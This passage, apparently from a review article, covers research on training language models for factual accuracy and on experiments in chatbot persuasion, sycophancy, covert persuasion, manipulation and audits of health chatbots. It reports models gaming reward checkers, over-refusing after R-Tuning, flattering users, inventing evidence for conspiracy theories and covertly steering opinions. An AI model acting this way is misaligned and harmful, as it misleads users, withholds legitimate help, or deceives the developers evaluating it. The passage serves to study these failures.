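| Support for claims in a survey paper or reference article (0 to 1) | 0.667 | 0.632 |
| Support for claims in web search results (0 to 1) | 0.647 | 0.600 |
| Certainty of the wording (1 to 6) | 4.837 | 4.869 |
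| Valid references (0 to 1) | 0.182 | 0 |

The specialist models did worse on all the accuracy measures, but the differences in the first two rows are small and the measures are unreliable. When people with degrees in the relevant fields judged a sample of claims, they agreed with the survey-paper check barely more often than chance. They agreed with the web check somewhat more often.

The result for references is firmer. All seven specialist models scored lower than their general counterparts, and the automatic check was correct for 90% of the references that a person verified by hand. The check tests only whether a cited work exists, so a real but irrelevant paper would pass.

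The effect also depended on the model. On the survey-paper check, four specialist models built on Qwen fell by 5 to 7 points, while two built on Tülu barely changed. Abu Ahmad and colleagues did not control for how each group had trained its model, so they cannot say whether the scientific text or the training method was responsible. They also conclude that specialist models are less confident internally but more assertive in their wording, which is true on average. However, the three largest specialist models gave their own words higher probabilities than their counterparts did, and no pair differed in the certainty of its wording by more than about 0.06 on the six-point scale.

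### How reinforcement learning rewards accuracy

Fine-tuning on examples gives a model answers to copy, while in reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers and the training program rewards the better ones. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a common version of reinforcement learning in *TruthRL* to reduce hallucinations in two small models.

For each question, the model writes a group of answers. A checker compares each one with a reference answer and labels it right, wrong or an abstention. A right answer earns a reward of 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely, with a penalty for moving too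 far from the original model.

For example, suppose a model is asked how many people took part in a little-known trial, and the group contains only "I don't know" and a wrong number. If every response except a right answer earned −1, both rewards would equal the average and the model would learn nothing from them. If abstaining earns 0 instead, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the normalized reward is +1 for "I don't know" and −1 for the wrong number. The model then becomes more likely to say "I don't know".

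A long answer has no single reference answer to compare it with, so *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) proposes retrieving documents related to the question and the model's response, then giving a reward of 1 if the documents support everything in the response and 0 otherwise. With this rule, no one has to decide how much credit to give a response with one error.

### Changing the reward for abstaining

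When a model's guesses are sometimes right, the size of the reward for abstaining determines whether it learns to guess or abstain. Suppose that its guesses about obscure trials are right 40% of the time and that it can't distinguish the right guesses from the wrong ones. With the rewards above, guessing earns an average of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The model would therefore do better to guess if abstaining earned −0.5, and to respond "I don't know" if abstaining earned 0.

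A reward of +0.5 for abstaining would make it the better choice even when guesses are right 70% of the time, because guessing earns only 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. In general, if abstaining earns *a*, answering is better when the chance of being right is above (1 + *a*)/2. The same reasoning gives the scoring thresholds for tests.

Wei and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B with different rewards for abstaining, then tested them with retrieved documents on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The second column is calculated from the formula, and the others show what the models did.

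| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | Any | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The models responded to the incentives. Raising the reward from −1 to 0 removed 20 wrong answers per hundred questions, but also about 4 right ones. Raising it again to +0.5 was less useful, because it removed more right answers (6.1) than wrong ones (3.6).

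Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward, but their main score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which matches the rewards they used in training. The model trained with +0.5 is preferable if a wrong answer does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good, which is probably the case for questions about drug doses.

Training raised the share of right answers only when the models had documents to read. Without documents, Llama's wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5% on average across four sets of questions, while its right answers slipped from 32.1% to 31.0%. The training had taught it to abstain more often but had not given it more knowledge. The other model, Qwen2.5 7B, lost more right answers. On the hardest set, it ended up abstaining on 91% of questions, and its right answers fell from 7.9% to 3.6%.

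*KARL* (2026) reports that models trained with the same kind of reward, a fixed three-way one, often learned to abstain on every question. Early in training, many groups of answers contained only wrong answers and abstentions, so comparing answers within a group favoured abstaining before the model had found any right answers. Once every answer in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and learning stops. Wei and colleagues' models may have avoided this because they could already answer a fair share of the training questions.

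One possible remedy is to reward abstention only where the model lacks the answer. Wei and colleagues tried this by sampling 256 answers to each training question and treating the question as unknown if all of them were wrong. The share of wrong answers on CRAG rose from 19.4% to 21.9%. They suggest that these labels went out of date as the model learned. A simpler approach is to give a moderate reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that this could substantially reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

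### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

Developers often teach models to reason by rewarding correct final answers to mathematics problems. If declining earns no more than a wrong answer, this training does not reward a model for recognizing that a problem cannot be solved. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that all four small models they tested became less likely to decline unanswerable questions after such training. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before the training and 8% afterwards, although the prompt included an instruction to respond "I don't know" if it did not know the answer.

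In one problem, somebody erases a number from a list of consecutive integers and gives the average of the rest, and the task is to find the erased number. The researchers had removed the statement that the list starts at 1, without which the answer can't be determined. A model with ordinary reasoning training assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions written by OpenAI's o3-mini, and rewarded the model for declining to answer them. The table gives results for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct.

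| Test | Ordinary reasoning training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems declined | 8% | 85% |
| Unanswerable factual questions declined | 9% | 99% |
| School mathematics problems correct | 90% | 85% |
| Competition problems (AMC 2023) correct | 57% | 50% |

The improvement on unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, is striking because all the unanswerable training problems were mathematical. But Shi and colleagues did not test answerable factual questions, so a model that declined every question outside mathematics would have done just as well. Some of the lost accuracy in mathematics may come from flawed training data. In a check by hand, about 13% of the problems rewritten by o3-mini failed to meet the standard, and rewarding a model for declining a solvable problem teaches it to give up too easily.

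Recognising that a question is unanswerable also differs from recognising that one doesn't know the answer. A model can work out from the text of a problem that a number is missing, but it can't tell from the text of a question about a little-known trial whether it ever learned the answer. Shi and colleagues' reward still encourages guessing on questions like the second, because declining an answerable question earns no more than a wrong answer.

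A model can also reach the right answer through false statements. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) proposes rewarding the reasoning as well as the result. Another language model checks whether the evidence supports each sentence of the reasoning, and the average of these scores is added to the reward for a correct answer. This gives the model more detailed feedback, but the model can raise the average by adding obvious but true sentences, without correcting anything. If a supported sentence scores 1 and an unsupported one 0, reasoning with two supported sentences out of four scores 0.5, and adding four such sentences raises the score to 0.75.

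### Refusals, short answers and pleasing the checker

Training a model on examples of "I don't know" can make it refuse far too often. Wei and colleagues compared their reinforcement learning method with R-Tuning, which labels the questions a model cannot answer with "I don't know" and fine-tunes the model on those labels. Llama's developers used a related method. Before R-Tuning on CRAG, the model got 83.0% of the problems right in a separate test of school mathematics. Afterwards it got 2.4% right and abstained on 91.3%, so it had learned to decline even questions it could answer. The model trained with reinforcement learning abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right.

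An all-or-nothing reward for long answers may encourage a model to write less. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with 20 claims has a 36% chance of containing no errors, and an answer with 5 claims has a 77% chance. The model can get more reward by leaving out useful information or by making claims too vague to be wrong. A penalty for straying from the original model limits this, and *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* relies on it to preserve correct answers. However, a stronger penalty also preserves more of the original model's errors.

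A checker that rewards coverage can favor long answers. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that long answers can artificially raise scores on HealthBench because they have more chances to meet the physicians' criteria. The older GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 with answers averaging 2,313 characters, while GPT-6 Astra scored 56.9 with answers averaging 1,760. After an adjustment for length, GPT-5.5 scored 56.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3. These are test results, but a developer who used the unadjusted score as a training reward could easily end up with a wordier model and mistake it for a better one.

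A model might also learn the quirks of one checker. To test this, Wei and colleagues graded their trained model with three different language models. Its error rate on CRAG was between 18.2% and 20.2% with all three, so the improvement did not depend on which one did the grading. All three graders could still make the same mistake, such as accepting a claim that is stronger than the evidence supports.

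### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards, but the cards contain little about training for factuality. The card for OpenAI's GPT-5 reports "significant advances in reducing hallucinations". The card for GPT-6 Astra explains in general terms that the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning, but its sections on training and hallucinations do not describe any reward for factual accuracy. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the commercial models were trained with methods like those above.

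OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT conversations where users had reported a mistake. The conversations came from users of earlier models, so they over-represent questions those models got wrong, which may exaggerate the improvement. A lower error rate on these conversations also doesn't guarantee that a company's next model will abstain when it should. GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, still guessed on most of the AA-Omniscience questions it failed to answer correctly.

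Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that hallucination and sycophancy were "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, but raises a concern about "wet blanket" responses. As with the published experiments, developers have to check for excessive caution as well as errors. System cards compare finished models that differ in many ways, so neither company's results can show which part of training caused the improvement.

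### Questions with mixed evidence

Some gains from factuality training carry over to new questions. Wei and colleagues trained their models only on CRAG, but the models also gave fewer wrong answers on three other sets of factual questions and, for Llama, on school mathematics. However, every question in these tests has a reference answer, so a checker can label each response right or wrong.

Training on scientific questions in the same way could make a model's answers worse. In the earlier magnesium example, a grader with a short answer key could count a warning about small trials as an abstention. An answer that gave only the figure of 17 minutes would then earn a reward of 1, and one with the warning would earn 0, so the model would learn to leave out the uncertainty.

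Checking a model's claims against retrieved documents avoids the need for a single reference answer, but it makes the reward depend on the quality of the documents. Abu Ahmad and colleagues used web searches to check scientific claims, and some of the evidence they retrieved came from social media.

Their results also give reason to doubt that success on one measure will bring success on others. Across 15,000 paragraphs from six models, most pairs of measures had a correlation close to zero. Even the two checks of whether evidence supported the claims had a correlation of only 0.22. A developer who trained a model to score better on either check could not assume that its references or expressions of certainty would also improve.

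Published ratings of the evidence, suggested earlier as a basis for test questions, could also be used to set rewards. A response that gave the 17 minutes and the low certainty would get full credit, and one that gave only the figure would get less. But someone would have to judge whether each response expressed the rating fairly, and people may disagree. In Abu Ahmad and colleagues' study, two annotators with degrees in the same field agreed only 72% of the time on the simpler question of whether the evidence supported a claim.

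## Experiments on how chatbots change people's beliefs

None of the tests described so far measured how an answer affects the reader. A false claim about magnesium does little harm, and a correction little good, if nobody believes it. To find out whether chatbots change minds, researchers have to measure people's beliefs before and after a conversation.

### How the experiments work

Participants first rate how strongly they believe a statement, usually from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign them to different conversations, such as one with a chatbot instructed to change their mind and one about an unrelated topic. Participants rate the statement again afterwards, and in some studies again weeks or months later. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups must come from the conversations.

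These experiments need an unrelated conversation for comparison because ratings can change without any persuasion. People selected for high ratings tend to give slightly lower ones the second time, because some of the first ratings were high by chance. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied people who believed a conspiracy theory and rated it about 81 on average. Belief in the theory fell by 1.4 points after a chat about a topic such as cats and dogs, and by 14.6 points after GPT-5.2 argued against the theory, so the arguments account for about 13 points of the drop.

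The same three researchers had reported in *Science* in 2024 that such conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. This surprised many psychologists, who had assumed that evidence hardly affects committed believers. Costello and his co-authors changed one feature of the conversations at a time in an experiment with GPT-4 to find out why they worked.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
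|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence clearly differed from the standard one. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than six or seven points, so some of the other features may have small effects. Still, facts and arguments evidently produced most of the change in belief. That is encouraging if the facts are true, but participants mostly had to trust the chatbot on that.

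### More claims and less accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind. The researchers had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, in conversations averaging nine minutes. They then used a model with web search to check 466,769 of the models' claims. Its ratings correlated closely (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers.

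Giving the chatbot personal information about the participant, such as age, politics and reasons for an opinion, added 0.43 points to the average shift in opinion, less than one would expect from warnings about individually targeted propaganda. Pretraining the model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points.

Prompts had a larger effect. The researchers compared eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the participant's moral values. The most effective was to supply a lot of facts and evidence. It shifted opinion by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from the instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

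Post-training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive. In the most successful method, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the participant's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the second model picked one. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 to 9 points, about the same as a version of GPT-4o.

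Changes that made models more persuasive mostly worked by getting them to make more claims. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The same changes also tended to make the claims less accurate. In one experiment, the share of GPT-4.5's claims that were accurate fell from 70% to 56% when the prompt asked for facts and evidence. The table shows three other comparisons.

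| Comparison | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o, compared with August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Llama models with replies picked for persuasiveness | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama models trained to copy persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |

Hackenburg and his co-authors also estimated that a model combining the most persuasive settings would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% inaccurate. By these figures, a participant would receive about three times as many accurate claims as usual and seven times as many inaccurate ones.

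### Whether falsehoods persuade better than truths

Accuracy may have fallen as persuasion rose because false claims are more persuasive than true ones. Alternatively, a model that makes as many claims as it can may run out of facts it can state accurately and start making errors.

The evidence favours the second explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all their conditions, inaccurate claims were also not associated with more persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*), "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth".

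False claims don't seem to be less persuasive than true ones. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), models outperformed every group of people they competed with, including debating champions and professional fundraisers. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants' ratings of whether their partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of claims that were inaccurate. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared.

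If readers can't tell true claims from false ones, a model's errors don't make it less persuasive. On many political questions, a model could find enough true facts to argue either side. Trying to persuade people of a false claim is a stricter test of whether the truth has an advantage.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran that test in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued either for or against it. A fact check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true. The instructions allowed the model to invent evidence in three of the experiments and required accurate claims in the other.

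| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for (points) | Fall in belief when arguing against (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate claims only | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

When models could invent evidence, arguing for the truth was not consistently more persuasive on average than arguing for a falsehood, but it produced very large changes in belief more often. In the first experiment, 16% of participants changed their belief by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. People who are unsure are probably easier to persuade than firm sceptics, so these figures aren't evidence that a chatbot could persuade someone who already rejects a theory.

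GPT-5.2, which the table omits, mostly did not promote the theories when instructed to. It argued for them in 21% of conversations, argued against them in 63% and refused in 16%. Belief in the theories fell by 14 points on average. The paper's abstract describes this as refusing "almost entirely", but 21% is a sizeable exception. The other three recent models followed the instruction in 88% to 97% of conversations, and 41% to 89% of their claims in support of the theories were false.

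The abstract also states that participants rated the chatbot as more informative and collaborative when it promoted a theory. This was true in the first two experiments. But when the researchers pooled all four and counted only conversations in which the model followed its instructions, participants gave higher ratings to the chatbot that argued against the theory. It is therefore unclear whether people prefer a chatbot that misleads them.

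In the first experiment, a correction reversed the AI's effect on belief. The researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. But the correction came immediately and addressed the specific claims each person had heard, which would rarely happen for someone misled by a chatbot in everyday life.

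Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. Arguments against the theory reduced the share who would publish a post supporting it by 24 percentage points. Arguments for it raised that share by about 9 points with Claude and with Grok, though neither increase was statistically significant, and made no clear difference with Gemini. People may be more careful about what they publish than what they privately believe, since a false post can damage their reputation. Nobody published their post, so the experiment measured only intentions.

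### What agreeable answers do to judgement

A chatbot can also mislead people without being told to persuade them, by agreeing with what they already think. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, examines how this kind of sycophancy affects people.

Cheng and her co-authors first measured how often 11 models endorsed a user's behaviour. In 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The best-known figure, that models affirm users "49% more often than humans", seems to be an average of percentage-point gaps rather than a relative increase, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero can't be calculated.

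The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Those who received endorsement rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. In another experiment, some participants believed the advice came from a person. They trusted it more than advice labelled as AI, but the label did not significantly change how much the advice affected their judgement.

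The design has no neutral chatbot, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The gap between the groups could therefore come partly from criticism making people more willing to apologise, and the experiments can't separate this from the effect of endorsement. A conflict between friends also lacks the kind of correct answer a medical question may have.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants tried to discover a hidden rule. A popular chatbot's default replies made them more confident but brought them no closer to the rule. Simulations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) suggest that warning people about a chatbot's tendency to agree would help somewhat. Simulated users who allowed for this tendency became trapped in false beliefs much less often than those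 who did not, but some still became trapped.

### Lasting effects

Most of the shift in opinion fades. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the contest between AI and human experts by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found a shift in moral judgements that was still present after two weeks, but the study had only about 50 participants, so the size of the shift is very uncertain.

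These studies looked at the effects of one or a few conversations, but many people use a chatbot every day. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned 1,400 American adults to an agreeable, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI asked it for personal advice 12 times over three weeks. The harm from the agreeable AI extended to how participants felt about dealing with other people, which they found more effortful and less satisfying.

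### From opinions to actions

How much a chatbot changes people's opinions is also a poor guide to how much it changes what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask British adults to sign real petitions. Signing required entering a name and email address on a separate website. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, but the versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst of eight for getting people to sign. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause.

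If the same holds for health, a chatbot that convinces someone that magnesium works might not be the one that gets them to buy it. None of these experiments tested that, and buying capsules costs money, unlike signing a petition.

### Persuasion in everyday use

The researchers arranged the conversations in all of these experiments, so the results may not carry over to everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied what happens when people talk to a chatbot about whatever they like. They built a chatbot app, and 3,160 Americans used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others kept the ordinary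 version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. If participants had voted on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the open conversation would have changed it by about 21 points.

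One reason is that the subject seldom came up. Only 60% of the participants with the covert version saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added an economics story to the app's daily news and suggested economic topics to everyone. Another reason is evidently that a passing mention has less effect than a discussion. Even if the effect came entirely from that 60%, it would average 0.034/0.6, or about 0.06 standard deviations, among them, only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

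Velez and his co-authors conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracies. This is convincing for subjects that users rarely raise, but less reassuring about science and health, because a person who asks whether a vaccine is safe has already raised the subject, which the covert chatbot had to wait for users to do. An earlier test in the same app is closer to that situation. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave either a balanced view or a favourable one. The favourable version shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later.

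### Honest persuasion and manipulation

Good evidence should change people's minds, so a large shift in belief is not in itself a sign of manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion by the method used. A rational persuader is open about their aim and gives relevant facts and sound reasons that the listener can examine. Manipulation bypasses that examination, so on this view it wrongs a person even if it fails or leads them to a true belief.

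The version of the debunking conversation in which participants knew the AI's aim is a fairly clear case of honest persuasion, provided its facts were right. The covert arguments about basic income were not honest persuasion, although many of them may have been true. Being open about the aim is not enough, because a chatbot could announce that it wants to sell magnesium and then invent a trial.

Akbulut and her colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. The model had a hidden goal, and was instructed to use particular manipulative techniques with some participants and not to deceive others. A control group read one-sided information cards instead. The model could change beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much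 people changed, so developers can't estimate one from the other. Developers who only count techniques could miss a model that rarely manipulates but does so effectively, while measuring only changed beliefs would also penalise a model that gave people good reasons.

### Whether accuracy rules are enough

A simple safeguard would be to require chatbots to tell people only true things. The best evidence that this works is the third experiment by Costello and colleagues. When the chatbot's instructions required accurate arguments, the share of false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories fell from 23% to 6%. Those arguments raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points instead of 11.9, while arguments against the theories worked about as well as before.

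Part of this improvement came from the 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory, often because it began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average in these conversations. In the rest, the model had about 64% of its usual effect. A model limited to accurate claims can therefore still promote a false theory, but somewhat less successfully.

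Selection can do this without a single false statement. Suppose that ten trials have tested a remedy, and that a trial comes out in its favour 60% of the time if the remedy works and 40% of the time if it doesn't. Three of the ten came out in favour. A user who starts at even odds should multiply them by 1.5 for each success and by 2/3 for each failure:

1.5³ × (2/3)⁷ = 0.20, or a belief of 16%

If a shop's chatbot describes only the three successes, and the user takes them to be all the evidence, the result is very different:

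1.5³ = 3.4, or a belief of 77%

Every claim would pass a fact check, yet the user's belief would become less accurate. Users could work out that the other seven trials had failed if they knew that there had been ten and that the shop mentioned every success, but few know either of these things.

Persuaders who are free to make false statements rarely mislead with true statements alone. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined 3,563 conversations with human and AI persuaders and found only 51 that contained true but misleading statements and no false ones. A ban on false statements would therefore remove the usual tactic, but it would also give persuaders a reason to mislead with true statements instead, which can work. Even in the most accurate quarter of standard GPT-4o's conversations in favour of conspiracy theories, belief rose by 11.5 points.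 That comparison was not randomised, so the theories in those conversations may have been easier to defend.

A stricter rule could require a chatbot to include the important facts on both sides. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) shows that this would also leave a gap, because a model can slant a summary through the order and wording of the facts. The study gave 12 model configurations six facts about a decision, three in favour and three against, and asked for a summary. In one version of the task, the model wrote on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to sign up. The goal hardly affected which facts the models included, but favourable facts tended to come earlier and the wording became more favourable to the institution, such as calling a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900". *JANUS* did not test whether readers were misled. It also gave the models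 only six facts, whereas a chatbot that can choose from everything it has learned could leave out far more.

The rule also has to bind the company that deploys the model. In the experiment, the instruction to be accurate was part of the prompt, and a shop that wanted to mislead its customers would leave it out. Developers can build in some protection, since GPT-5.2 usually resisted instructions to mislead even without being told to be accurate. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 lacked this protection.

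A chatbot with built-in protection against misleading selection of facts would need a test for it, and people disagree about what counts as misleading. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, human and AI judges agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category. A checker could instead compare the impression the whole answer leaves with an independent assessment of the evidence. For magnesium and insomnia, it could use Mah and Pitre's "low" rating of the evidence to catch a sales pitch made entirely of true sentences, but most questions people ask a chatbot have no such rating.

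## Audits of chatbots in public use

In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers told the model what to argue for. People who open ChatGPT or read the summary above their search results are instead using a finished product, with instructions, search tools and default settings chosen by the company. An audit tests that product by asking it questions and having people grade the answers. Broadcasters, fact-checkers, universities and campaign groups have all run audits, and their reported failure rates range from under 20% to 90%.

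### How an audit works

Auditors begin by choosing questions. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* describes an audit of answers about the 2024 UK general election. Researchers gathered 100 questions with verifiable answers, drawing on the work of fact-checking organisations, and put them to three chatbots.

Auditors then collect the answers and record the date, because a company can change its model at any time and web searches return different pages from day to day. Finally, people compare each answer with a reference answer or a list of criteria. Ideally, two people grade each answer independently, since they may disagree about what is misleading.

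The choice of questions probably affects an audit's result most. Some audits base their questions on the work of fact-checkers, who write about false claims that are spreading, so these questions are harder than average. Others use questions with a false premise, or questions on subjects where sellers have written many of the web pages. All of these are reasonable to test, but each audit's failure rate applies only to the kind of question it used.

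### Health questions designed to be difficult

In February 2025, Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice, and published the results in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. Two experts in each field rated 19.6% of the answers highly problematic and another 30% somewhat problematic, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the paper, *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026).

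*Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, a press release from the journal's publisher, BMJ Group, defines a problematic answer as one that could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment or harm if followed without professional guidance. This definition is broader than "false". The experts also looked for false balance between scientific and unscientific claims.

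Half of the questions were closed, often with one correct answer, and half were open-ended, typically asking for a list. The table shows the ratings for each type of question, calculated from the published counts and percentages.

| Kind of question | Not problematic | Somewhat problematic | Highly problematic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed (125 answers) | 75 | 41 | 9 |
| Open-ended (125 answers) | 51 | 34 | 40 |

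The chatbots gave highly problematic answers to 7% of closed questions and 32% of open-ended ones. The news site Stuff argues that the 32% figure matters more because most real health questions are open-ended. That is plausible, but the open-ended questions may have been harder in other ways too. One of them, "Which supplements are best for overall health?", invites a list of products whether or not the evidence supports any of them.

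The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition, athletic performance and stem cells. The press release reports that 29 of Grok's 50 answers were highly problematic. This figure probably covers both grades of problematic answer, since the five chatbots together gave only 49 highly problematic answers and the researchers found no significant overall difference in quality between them.

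*AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) lists the tested models as ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and Grok 2. These models were old by the time the paper appeared, and ChatGPT 3.5 dates from November 2022. The study is therefore good evidence that these products handled difficult health questions badly in early 2025, but weak evidence about the chatbots of late 2026.

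*Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, a November 2026 audit of newer chatbots, covers a single wrist injury. The raters found inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of 44 answers, four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash, but judged none potentially harmful. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity made no such errors. But each chatbot gave only 11 answers, and a chatbot that makes errors in 20% of its answers on average would still have about a 9% chance of making none in 11. A wrist injury also attracts far less misinformation than diets or stem cells, so the better result does not prove that chatbots have improved.

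### Links to clinics that sell stem cell treatments

Jeremy Snyder and colleagues examined the links that chatbots give users. From five cities in Europe and North America, they asked six chatbots ordinary questions about Alzheimer's, autism and cerebral palsy, such as "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports that the 540 queries produced 5,025 links. Of these, 49.1% led to research institutions, 23.4% to businesses that sell treatments to consumers, and 3.7% to government and other public institutions.

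The share of links that went to businesses was 53% for Meta's Llama, 28% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, 8% for DeepSeek, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok. The chatbots all answered the same questions, so differences this large suggest that a developer can do a lot to keep sellers out of a chatbot's sources.

About one in six of the business links went to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that does not involve stem cells. The researchers had not asked about this therapy. They believe the clinics published pages on stem cells just to appear in more searches. If so, the clinics influenced chatbots with methods that businesses have long used on search engines.

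The study did not measure how many answers were wrong, and a chatbot could cite a clinic while warning that its treatment is unproven. But Snyder describes information presented as "a sort of ground truth" with a small link to a source that appears reputable. An answer that repeated a clinic's own claims would still pass a test of citation precision.

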